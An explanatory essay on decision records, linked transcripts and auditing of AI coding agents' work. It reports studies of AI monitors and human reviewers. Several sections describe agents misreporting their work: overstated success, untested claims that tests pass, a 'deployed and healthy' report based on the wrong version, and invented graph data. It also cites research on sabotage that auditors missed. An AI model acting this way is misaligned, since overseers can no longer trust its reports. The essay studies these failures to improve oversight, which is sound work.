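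Garg's solution is for the developer to keep a document for each piece of work and update it whenever they settle something important. The example, for a notification service, has fewer than fifty lines. One table lists each decision with its reason and the rejected alternative. Its first row explains that the service uses an existing tool's retry feature directly because wrapping it in more code would be unnecessary. The rest of the document lists constraints, open questions and progress. With this document, Garg could start the third session in thirty seconds instead of spending 45 minutes explaining everything again. When the work is finished, the significant decisions become ADRs.

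Garg suggests no document for a quick question, only a few bullet points for work that takes less than an hour, and the full document for work that lasts several days or involves several developers.

An earlier proposal, *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (2024), has the AI keep the log and a person check it regularly. Garg sometimes asks the AI for a summary too, but edits it before adding it to the record. As the AI writes more of the record, its accuracy depends more on how well the AI describes its own work, and the person has to think less.

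A living document is also harder to audit because its author keeps changing it. *Repository memory*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes two separate files that solve most of this problem. One contains current instructions, which agents read at the start of every session. Developers must correct it whenever the code changes, because an outdated instruction will mislead agents in every later session. An auditor would want the other file, a dated history of reasons. Developers add entries but never change old ones, and agents search it when they need to know why something is the way it is. In the slides' example, the history explains that the obvious fix for a bug doesn't work, so that nobody tidies up the code and brings the bug back.

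### Which choices need a record

*Lore* repeats the objection that ADRs miss the far more numerous small choices, such as a module's retry logic. It proposes putting structured notes about such choices in the commit message, which stays attached to the change.

That is a good place for most small choices, but ADRs need not be limited to big designs. A team can choose which decisions to record by their consequences rather than by the size of the edit. Nygard's test is whether a decision affects the system's structure, interfaces or dependencies, how developers build it, or general qualities such as speed and reliability. The retry limit meets this test, even though it is one number in a settings file.

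But the test is hard to apply. An architect in the Swedish study thought deciding whether a change deserved an ADR might be the hardest part. The teams in that study considered how complicated the logic was, how much of the system the change affected and how many developers it involved. Some people also suggested considering how critical the component was.

A workable threshold is to write a record if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

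- Could a mistake cost people outside the team money, or harm their safety, privacy or legal rights?
- Would it take more than a day to undo?
- Will another team or a later decision depend on it?
- Did we reject an option that a colleague is likely to try again?

The retry limit and the timeout both meet the first condition. A variable name meets none of the conditions, so a line in the commit message is enough. If a test can enforce the choice, the UT Austin slides recommend writing the test instead of a note. The payments team could write one that fails if all the attempts together take longer than the checkout page will wait.

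A threshold doesn't help with a choice that nobody noticed, which was the problem with the timeout. The team could list the settings that affect customers' money and use software to block any change to them until a decision record mentions each altered value. The engineer would then have learned about the timeout before release, without having to suspect anything. This works only for places the team thought to list. If an agent drops incomplete rows from a dataset in a script the team didn't list, no rule will require a record, and the auditor will need the transcript to find out.

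## The case for a short record linked to the full log

A team can write a short decision record that people will read in everyday work and link it to the full transcript for settling disputes. A colleague or auditor starts with the record and opens the transcript to check any claim that matters or looks doubtful. The transcript also contains choices that the record's author never noticed, such as the five-second timeout in the retry case.

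The simplest version keeps a summary and the full log in one folder. *Why You Should Git-Commit Your AI Agent's Research, Not Just Its Code* describes a proposal by the developer Mark Fletcher, who had fixed a calendar bug with an AI's help, lost the session, and had to work out the solution again when the bug came back. Fletcher suggests saving a "case" alongside the code after each long investigation, with a readable summary, the session transcript and any other logs. But a reader who doubts one sentence of the summary still has to search the whole transcript. A linked record avoids that search by linking each claim to the passage that supports it.

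### How a link works

A short record needs fixed points in the full log to link to. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a common format for transcripts. Each session has an identifier, and another kind of identifier links a command to its output. Identifiers for individual entries are optional in the February version, although a linked record can't work without them.

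The linked log also has to stay unchanged. The draft provides for a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes a character of the file, it no longer matches its hash. The draft also provides for a cryptographic signature and recommends storage that doesn't allow overwriting. Someone other than the developer should hold the signing key, because otherwise the developer could edit the log and sign it again.

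These measures protect a transcript only after it is signed. A developer can repeat a session, sign the cleaner version and still get a valid signature. A signed transcript can also contain false explanations from the agent.

Links also break if someone deletes the transcript. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping transcripts for at least 12 months, but a decision may stay in force for much longer. One solution is to keep the decision record for as long as the decision matters, attach copies of the linked passages to it, and delete the rest of the transcript earlier. However, nobody can then search the deleted text for anything the record's author missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a stricter design for agents' memory, in which software only adds to the original record and builds shorter versions from it.

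### Two sentences from the retry record

Here are two sentences from the engineer's ADR, with links to the transcript added:

| Original sentence | Linked version |
|---|---|
| In September, 2,150 charges went through on a retry, 2,064 of them (96%) by the third. | In September, 2,150 charges went through on a retry, 2,064 of them (96%) by the third (entry 17, query and output). |
| The agent reports that all tests pass, but I haven't run them. | The agent reports that all tests pass (entry 64, self-report). The log contains no test run, only a search of the test files (entry 38). |

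The first sentence barely changes, but an auditor can now find the query and rerun it. The second changes a lot. The engineer could have linked it to entry 64 alone, but that would show only that the agent made the claim. A better rule is that any claim about work done must link to the action log. The engineer would then have looked for the test run and found none.

Some claims, such as the one about the phone call, can't be linked to a logged passage. For these, the record should state that no log exists and name someone an auditor can ask.

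The auditor has to check that a linked passage exists and judge whether it supports the conclusion. Entry 17, for example, supports the 96% figure but not the shorter timeout.

### Linking code to the session that produced it

Nobody will link every line of code to its source conversation by hand. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from a company that sells a coding tool, describes how software can record which lines of a file came from which conversation. A developer who wonders about a line asks Git which commit last changed it, looks up the trace for that commit, and follows a link to the conversation. A hash of the lines helps software find them after someone moves them. But the draft leaves open where to store the traces and how to handle a rewritten commit history, and either problem could break the links.

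If the tools didn't record a link at the time, software can sometimes infer it. *RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The system saves the chats and keeps a hidden history of the code that includes every saved file and many unsaved edits. Copilot's chat files contain the exact text the AI proposed and the name of the file it was meant for. RECAP compares this text line by line with the edits of the next five minutes, allowing for small differences, and scores each match.

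RECAP captured 2,034 prompts and 8,239 edits from 41 students during a two-week assignment in a university course. In one session, a student pasted the same error message into the chat three times in 11 minutes. The AI gave a different diagnosis each time, and each repair led back to the original error. An auditor needs both the chat and the code to see that the student kept returning to the same error, because the chat alone would show three confident answers and the code alone would show three edits to one file.

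Twelve of the 41 students left edits but no chats. He and colleagues attribute this to AI tools they weren't recording, such as ChatGPT in a browser. RECAP flags large or very fast additions as probably coming from elsewhere, but it can't recover the missing conversation. The paper gives no error rate for the matching, so an auditor should treat an inferred link as a lead and prefer an identifier that software recorded at the time.

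### The Idaho National Laboratory framework

The most complete attempt at this approach comes from nuclear engineering. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for using coding agents on TMAP8, a program developed at Idaho National Laboratory that simulates how tritium moves through materials and gets trapped in them. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that most fusion designs use as fuel.

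TMAP8's developers follow NQA-1, a quality-assurance standard for the nuclear fission industry with around 150 requirements for software. Fusion programs don't have to comply. The standard requires a documented process that others can trace, and verification by someone other than the person who did the work. Its drafters assumed that people would write the code. The Idaho framework adapts it to agents as follows:

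- Before work starts, there must be an issue, a numbered page that gives the purpose of the change, the design reasons and the expected effects.
- Every commit refers to the issue and discloses how much the AI did and what kind of work it was.
- The session logs go into version control with the code.
- Automated tests run on every contribution, and the project rejects any that fail.
- An independent human reviews the change. A second AI may help but can't replace the reviewer.
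- The person directing the agent counts as the author and answers for everything submitted.

The issue is the short record here, and the commits connect it to the code and the logs.

The researchers tried the framework on two validation cases, in which a simulation has to reproduce published measurements. The first concerned tritium escaping from a ceramic damaged by neutrons. A developer used Claude Code, with the Opus 4.6 model, to translate a published model of this process into TMAP8. The agent reproduced an ambiguity in the original paper and left out a term for tritium released as heat repairs the damage, so the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium. Human review and extensive testing exposed the error, which automated checks alone had missed.

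The second case concerned deuterium, another form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten with a thin layer of oxide. No published model existed, so the developer and the agent, Codex with ChatGPT 5.4, had to invent one. The agent first recommended treating the oxide and the tungsten as separate regions, but this proved needlessly complicated, and they switched to a continuous description. The work took about 70 commits. The finished code shows only the second approach, so a later reader would have to look in the logs or commits to find the first. When asked to read measurements off a graph, the agent also made up some data points without expressing any doubt, and the team had to read the graph by hand.

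A written rule was not enough to ensure that the logs were kept, because the agents failed to follow instructions in their instruction file during long sessions. Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend a script that automatically copies the session log into each commit.

The logs also grew quickly, and the researchers suggest keeping recent logs in full and storing "simplified or compressed" versions of older ones. Compression can preserve every word, but simplifying a log may remove the passage that a link points to. Audits often come late, when the log may already have been simplified.

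Their most important finding for a linked record is that the readable summaries an AI wrote of the logs "abbreviated or obscured" the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways. The paper gives no count or example, so it is hard to know how bad the problem was. The researchers propose telling the AI to preserve critical decisions and key prompts. That may help, but it leaves the AI to judge which decisions were critical. It would be safer for the person responsible to write the short record and use the AI's summary to find the relevant parts of the log.

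The trial shows that a team working under strict rules can keep disclosures, reasons and session logs together. It gives little evidence that the logs help an auditor, because the researchers credit review and testing with finding the missing term and describe no later audit by an outsider.

### Records that software makes as it decides

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a system that chooses between tools or services automatically and records each choice in a fixed form as it makes it. Suppose a compliance officer asks for a regulatory report on a dataset. The system lists the tools that could produce it, removes any that break a policy (for example, by processing European data in the United States), ranks the rest and picks the best. It then saves a decision artifact, which contains the options, the policies, the reason for each rejection and the basis for the final choice. The artifact's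 identifier would also appear in the logs of the work that follows, so an auditor could trace the choice to its results.

Chernov tested a prototype on ten pairs of configuration files for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. One file in each pair complied with a published policy and the other broke it. Chernov compared the results with the log of an ordinary checker, which receives one file and accepts or rejects it.

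| Audit question | Decision artifact | Checker's log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again? | Yes | No |

The score of six to two is limited evidence because Chernov chose the questions. An ordinary checker sees only one option, so its log could hardly list the alternatives. The test also didn't include a full agent transcript, which might have answered more of the questions. The prototype's records were incomplete too. Of the seven things a decision artifact should contain, it fully recorded three, partly recorded three and left out the context of the decision.

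For each of the ten decisions, Chernov used only the artifact to select the highest-ranked option that had passed the policies, and each time it was the option the system had chosen. This confirms that the choices followed from the recorded results, but not that those results were right, because a mistaken policy check would lead to the same mistaken choice again. To test the results themselves, an auditor would also need the policies and the original inputs.

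To replay a decision, an auditor runs a fixed procedure on the recorded inputs and checks whether the result matches the original. The auditor can also change one input to see whether the choice changes, which directly tests whether a stated reason mattered. If the auditor instead asks the model months later why it chose five seconds, the model will write new text, which may be plausible and even correct, without making the decision again.

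Language models are hard to replay exactly because the same version can give different outputs for the same input. An auditor could still run the retry session twenty times without the engineer's hint that three was probably right. If the agent still nearly always recommended three, the hint probably had little effect on its advice, though the engineer's own reasons would remain unknown.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a record of inputs, logic, confidence, authorisation and any human override, and acknowledges a similar limit. The record can be enough to reconstruct a decision made by rules, or by rules combined with machine learning. For a system that relies on machine learning alone, it documents the authorisation around the output but not the model's internal reasoning.

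### Objections to linked records

An author can be as selective with links as with words, so a record can mislead readers even if every link works. For example, the engineer could link the 96% figure to entry 17 and never mention the new timeout at entry 31.

The best reply is to also have software compare the files before and after the session and list every changed value that no claim in the record accounts for. In the retry case, that list would include the timeout, even though the team had never marked it as an important setting. The check is weaker when the harm lies inside a larger change. If the record links to a new data-cleaning script, the software may count the whole script as covered, including the line that drops incomplete rows.

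Readers may also ignore the links. None of these proposals measured how often anyone follows them, and readers could place undeserved trust in a page of links that nobody has opened. But even infrequent checks are likely to reach a false claim if an author makes many. Suppose an author puts one false claim in each of twenty records, and a reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of opening any given link. The reviewer has an 88% chance of opening the link for at least one false claim (1 − 0.9²⁰). This helps only if the team does the checks and the reviewer recognises the problem on seeing it, which may depend on how the software presents the log.

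The most practical objection to keeping both records is the extra work, since someone has to write the page and add the links, and the organisation still has to store and protect the transcript. Solozobov suggests matching the amount of evidence to the risk, with minimal data for every decision, more context for those that cross a threshold, and full records for high-stakes ones. That seems sensible, although the feasibility estimates come from published benchmarks, not from running the scheme in a company. A software team could similarly have its tools link ordinary commits to their sessions, and reserve written records with checked links for changes like the retry limit.

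An AI could also propose the links, leaving the engineer to open and confirm each one. This takes time but is worthwhile, because the engineer in the retry case had never looked at most of the log. Linking doesn't make a transcript less sensitive, but a team can let everyone read the decision record while restricting the transcript to people with a reason to check it. Birkholz and colleagues note that the organisation may then need to record who opened the transcript.

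## Whether reviewers find the faults in a long transcript

A transcript can settle a dispute only if somebody reads it and notices the fault, and an auditor may not have time to read every transcript. For example, if an organisation made 500 AI-assisted decisions in a year, each with a 60,000-word transcript and a 400-word decision record, an auditor reading 250 words a minute would need 2,000 hours to read the transcripts, about a full working year, and a little over 13 hours to read the records.

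Transcripts that long are not unusual. Sun and colleagues tested AI monitors on 100 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. The logs averaged about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 40,000 words of ordinary English. In the longest third, a typical log had about 86,000 tokens.

In 100 hours, the auditor can read 25 transcripts. If 10 of the 500 decisions are faulty, the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 40%. If the auditor also misses half of the faults in what they read, the chance of finding one falls to about 22%. To have a 95% chance of including a faulty decision in the sample, they would have to read about 130 transcripts, which would take more than 500 hours.

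An auditor who found no faults in 25 transcripts could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of the decisions are faulty, and even that assumes the auditor missed nothing.

Reading the records first takes little time and might help a lot. It leaves 87 hours, enough for 21 transcripts. If the records don't help the auditor find the faults, the chance of including a faulty decision drops only from 40% to 35%. If they help enough that one in ten of the decisions the auditor picks is faulty, instead of one in fifty, the chance rises to nearly 90%. In the retry case, the engineer's first record wouldn't have helped, because it left out the timeout, but the fuller version would have, because it included the fact that nobody had checked how quickly the processor responds.

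The auditor could also skim. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If a fault is present, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. Each further hour adds less to that chance than the hour before. If an auditor finds half the faults in a full four-hour reading, κ is about 346 minutes, and the auditor would find 16% in a single hour. An auditor who gave 100 transcripts an hour each would find 0.32 faults on average, compared with 0.25 from reading 25 in full. The gain is small, and it depends on skimming being as effective per minute as careful reading. That is doubtful for a fault that shows only when the reader compares two distant entries.

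### What people miss in agents' logs

All of these figures depend on how many faults a reader misses, which a few experiments have measured. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

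In the opening study, people gave the agent several tasks at once and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a takeaway order. The participant read this and believed it, although the order on the screen contained two.

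In the next study, people judged finished runs with the help of one of three summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. When people explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A transcript consists mostly of process, and a sensible series of steps can reassure a reader about a bad result.

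For the final study, the researchers built a display that added requirements, assumptions, highlights and links to the ordinary log. Each person had about five minutes to judge each of eight finished runs, half of which had wrong answers. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary log, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

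Judging by the published averages, even this small gain came from people no longer rejecting correct answers. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but the new one raised their average confidence in those mistakes from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The groups were small, and many participants redid the task in a browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. A plausible reason for the extra confidence is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed in its log to have met, whether or not it had. In the retry case, an auditor might have seen a tick beside "All tests pass".

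Faults are also easy to miss in short pieces of work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

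In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the automatic checks, but in 23 of those they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

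A reviewer of the retry decision could easily make the same mistake by rerunning the September query, getting 96% again, and thinking they had checked the evidence. To find the fault, they would have to ask what happens when the processor takes seven seconds to approve a charge.

Skill and time both seem to matter. Beginners in Python, the language used, fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. After the researchers told them how they had done on the first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement,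 but the result suggests that auditors would improve if somebody told them what they had missed.

Longer and more expert audits can fail too. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave AI-assisted auditors full research logs and 90 minutes for each project. The auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

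### Clearer displays of the same log

Much of a log doesn't help a reviewer check the result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents. The average run had about 12 steps, and a person needed only three of them to verify the answer. The others were mostly dead ends, failed clicks and scrolling. Labelling all 1,177 steps took two researchers about 20 hours in total.

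One program picks out the relevant web pages an AI agent visited and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches in place. It found 86% of the relevant pages, so users did not see about one in seven. In a study with 14 people, those who completed a task correctly did so faster with the program.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect for VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's log as a diagram of linked actions and marks failures in red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about extracts from real sessions, such as where an error had occurred or what had caused it, using the diagram for five and the ordinary text log for the other five. They averaged 44.0 seconds a question with the diagram and 99.7 with the log, and answered 95% correctly with the diagram and 76% with the log. The researchers tested their own tool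 and wrote the questions, so an independent test might find a smaller advantage.

Two other tests support the same conclusion. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a rival viewer for agents' logs. In its study, eight people answered 93% of questions correctly with the viewer, compared with 80% with an existing tool. *ReTrace* (2025) asked people what share of a model's reasoning text was spent checking the model's own answer. The median error was 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 with either of two diagrams.

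These results mostly apply to an auditor who already knows the symptom, since anyone asked "which command failed?" knows that something failed. The last Magentic-UI study is more relevant to reviewing a change before release, and it found that checking was faster but detection was no better. The diagram would also show the five-second timeout as a successful edit, with nothing in red.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people AI reasoning in six formats, some of it with one planted error. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also mistook correct reasoning for errors more often, and they often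 trusted these formats while being unwilling to check them. The examples averaged only about four steps, so plain text might lose its advantage in a long log. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing errors in longer reasoning complained that it was repetitive and hard to follow, especially where the model had corrected itself or changed direction.

### Irrelevant evidence and lapses of attention

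Accounting researchers have studied how irrelevant details affect auditors' judgements. In *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (1992), Karl Hackenbrack gave auditors evidence about a company's fraud risk, sometimes mixed with irrelevant details. Those details made their judgements less extreme. Sandra Shelton found in 1999 that this happened to less senior auditors but not to managers and partners. These experiments used short written cases, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a log of 60,000 words. But if three-quarters of a log is irrelevant, as in the web-browsing runs, a reader who notices a worrying entry may take it less seriously than they should.

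Extra material takes up readers' attention even when nobody has asked them to examine it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which an AI proposed a fix for each comment a reviewer made on a colleague's code. Reviewers who could see the proposals spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well. When Meta collapsed the proposals, so that reviewers had to click to see one, the delay disappeared. A team that attaches transcripts to its decision records should probably collapse them by default too, although this makes it more likely that nobody will open them.

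Attention also fades when faults are rare. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Dissanayake and colleagues cite later research in which people monitored automated systems less closely once the systems had proved reliable. Their own experiment offers weak evidence of the same effect. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 cases when they had done one trouble-free task in between. The drop is large, but only six people were in the second situation.

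An auditor reading the 500 constructed decisions would read 49 sound ones for every faulty one. To keep readers alert, the organisation could add a few transcripts with known faults. This would also show roughly what share of faults the readers miss, which the auditor needs to know before drawing any conclusion from a sample in which they found none.

### Letting an AI read the logs

An AI can review every transcript without the boredom that affects human reviewers. Sun and colleagues tested how well this works. In one part of their benchmark, they cut each of the 100 coding sessions just before the user objected to something the agent had done. An AI monitor then read the shortened log and had to identify which decision the user should check and where the evidence was.

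Eight models read the raw logs and pointed to at least one of the right passages in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. When the researchers grouped each log into requests, actions and responses, with every item linked to its source, the range rose to 37% to 61%. The models also did worse on longer sessions. For three of them, the average hit rate on raw logs fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest. Grouping raised the rate in the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

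The scoring was generous in counting a single correct passage as a hit, but harsh in giving a monitor no credit for a real problem that the user hadn't complained about. The eight models also didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which are more capable and might do better. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a clean report from an AI monitor as proof that a decision was sound.

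Even a mediocre monitor can be very useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read. In the constructed case, suppose an AI reads all 500 transcripts and flags five of the ten faulty decisions, along with 49 of the 490 sound ones. The auditor then picks 25 transcripts from those 54 instead of from all 500. Even if they still miss half of the faults they read, their chance of finding at least one rises from 22% to about 74%. But no person would see the other five faults. Spending part of the 100 hours on transcripts that the AI passed would be sensible, since the auditor would have no other way to learn what kinds of fault it overlooks.

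How carefully an AI checks can also depend on what it is told about the work. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings, against the filings. When Lijo told it accurately how often the briefs were wrong, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures on average and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. Lijo tested only one model, with costs spelled out in its instructions, but a company still shouldn't tell its monitor that the coding agent is reliable unless it has measured the agent's reliability.

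People and AI may miss different things, which is an argument for using both. In *GADR* (2026), senior developers listed 23 design decisions from the transcripts of five meetings, and an AI wrote 17 records that covered about 18 of them. For two of the meetings, the AI also found decisions that the developer had missed but the transcript supported. But it sometimes recorded a tentative idea as a settled decision, so an auditor who relied on its records could wrongly conclude that a team had abandoned a plan it never adopted.

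### The transcript against the document alone

None of these studies compares a transcript with a decision record. No experiment seems to have given some human auditors the full transcript of a decision and others the responsible person's own account of it, then counted the faults each group found.

The closest study is *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026), which used AI models as reviewers. Farrag planted nine faults in each of 47 public software design documents. For each document, an AI wrote a conversation in which a developer and an assistant agreed on the design. One reviewer received the document and the conversation, while another, using the same model, received only the document.

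| Planted fault | Found with document and conversation | Found with document only |
|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts an agreed requirement | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The fault is visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

One design document gave a chat command a five-minute expiry, but the decision in the conversation was 60 seconds. The design was clear and consistent, so a reader needed the conversation to see the contradiction. The 0.2% partly reflects the method, because Farrag kept only the contradictions that test readers missed when they read the document alone.

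The 62.4% is more interesting. A good reader can often tell that a document has a gap without knowing what should fill it. For example, a reader of the engineer's first record of the retry decision might have asked how long the service waits for each answer.

The conversation didn't distract the reviewer from faults in the document, and making it longer did little harm. On 15 of the documents, Farrag expanded the conversation from about 2,000 words to about 10,000, and the reviewer still found 92% of the missing decisions. But even those conversations were much shorter than many agent logs, and they stated each agreement once in plain words. The timeout in the retry case would be harder to catch this way, because nobody discussed it with the agent, so the reviewer would have to notice the edit without a broken agreement to point to it.

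Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Farrag tested the reviewers on 11 older documents, each with a fault that developers had later corrected. The documents' conversations added no new information. The reviewers found three of the faults with the conversation and four without it.

Giving the AI reviewer the conversation helped more than asking it again with only the document. Of the 141 decisions that Farrag had removed, the document-only reviewer missed 43 in all three of its attempts. With the conversation, the reviewer found those 43 decisions in 110 of 129 attempts. An AI monitor may therefore miss the same faults each time, and running it repeatedly could make an auditor more confident without finding many more.

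Farrag suggests that a short decision record could give a reviewer the agreed requirements with less reading than the full conversation requires, but didn't test one. The record would have to contain the right requirements, and whoever left a decision out of the design might leave it out of the record too. People might also gain less from the conversation than the AI did. Reading 10,000 words takes 40 minutes at 250 words a minute, and a tired reviewer could easily miss the one sentence that mentions 60 seconds.

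## How accurate an AI's own account of its work is

A reviewer without time for the whole log will probably read the agent's closing message instead. The engineer in the retry case did this, and the first decision record repeated the agent's 96% figure and, like the agent's message, left out the timeout. So an AI's mistakes can end up in a record that a person wrote and signed.

### What self-reports leave out

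Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its self-report across 5,851 coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. Their main measure is omission, the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions mentioned ÷ actions logged)

If an agent carries out 44 actions and mentions four of them in its self-report, its omission is 1 − 4/44, or 0.91. In the study, omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable report, which means agents mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

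A self-report can reasonably omit some actions. One that covered every action would be as long as the log, and readers don't need a list of the files an agent opened. The formula also gives every action the same weight. In the retry case, the agent could safely omit that it had read the settings file, but omitting the new timeout hid the cause of the double charges, and the formula counts the two omissions equally.

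The method also raises the figure. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all seven files" counts as mentioning only one edit. A session with the study's median counts of 59 actions and four claims can't score below 0.93, however good the report is.

The researchers also measured recoverability, how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the self-report alone. They gave an AI model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading, editing or running a command. They compared this list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the list includes wrong items or misses real ones. The mean was 0.20. Length limits this score too, since a model that correctly inferred four actions from a 59-action session would score only 0.13. An auditor can't rebuild a session from its self-report, but neither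 figure shows that the reports mislead anyone.

An agent's report that leaves things out is also only a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove its code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

The reports that agents wrote after departing from their plans are more worrying. On average, agents abandoned 28% of the steps in their stated plans. To test whether a report followed the plan or the log, the researchers reduced all three to sequences of action types. They calculated the share of the report's sequence that appeared in the plan, in the same order, and subtracted the share that appeared in the log. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but read another file after the edit and then stop. If its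 report mentions the edit and a test run, both steps are in the plan but only the edit is in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The median score was zero across the 2,327 sessions where the researchers could calculate it, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and after the largest departures the report usually resembled the abandoned plan more than the log. Part of this correlation follows from how the score is calculated. When the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score can't be positive. But the calculation doesn't force scores to be positive after large departures. An auditor who finds a plan at the start of a transcript and a matching report at the end may think each confirms the other, but the agent wrote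 both and may have done something else in between.

The researchers also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their estimate that 35% of all claims were unsupported was too unreliable to draw a conclusion from. They used an AI model to decide whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle. To check the model, they judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model marked 66 as supported, compared with only 36 in the hand coding. It accepted 37 claims that were rejected by hand, and rejected seven that were accepted by hand. The researchers could still use the omission figure, because a model that accepted too much would count too many actions as mentioned, so true omission could only be higher.

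### How often self-reports are false

Two months later, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, manually checked one report from each of 435 SWE-chat sessions. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and the log, and another verified the result. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the records supported, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. The researchers did not count a claim as unsupported merely because the agent hadn't tested it. Each report had about six checkable claims, and most of the claims passed this check, so an auditor can't treat one accurate sentence as a sign that the next is accurate too.

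The same researchers classified, by type of mistake, 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review before accepting. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place and the pull request was unchanged. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" after running a health check on the previous version.

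A careless linked record would not reveal the problem with that health check. An engineer could link "deployed and healthy" to the log entry, and an auditor who opened the link would find a genuine, successful result. The auditor would also have to notice which version the result described.

Yang and colleagues built a checker for self-reports using GPT-6 Astra. Using the log and instructions based on the common kinds of mistake, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they asked the same model only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The researchers wrote both the instructions and the labels, so the checker might do worse against someone else's labels. Still, it did far better than one would expect from the failed check on 99 claims, which used an older and smaller model. A team could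 reasonably run a check like this on every self-report before an engineer relies on it.

Developers catch some false reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions, including many from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. In 23% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. This figure leaves out every false report that the developer believed, so it is not the rate of false reports. Such episodes became less common during the period studied, but misreporting made up a growing share of them, possibly because agents improved faster at other things.

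### Silence about unfinished work

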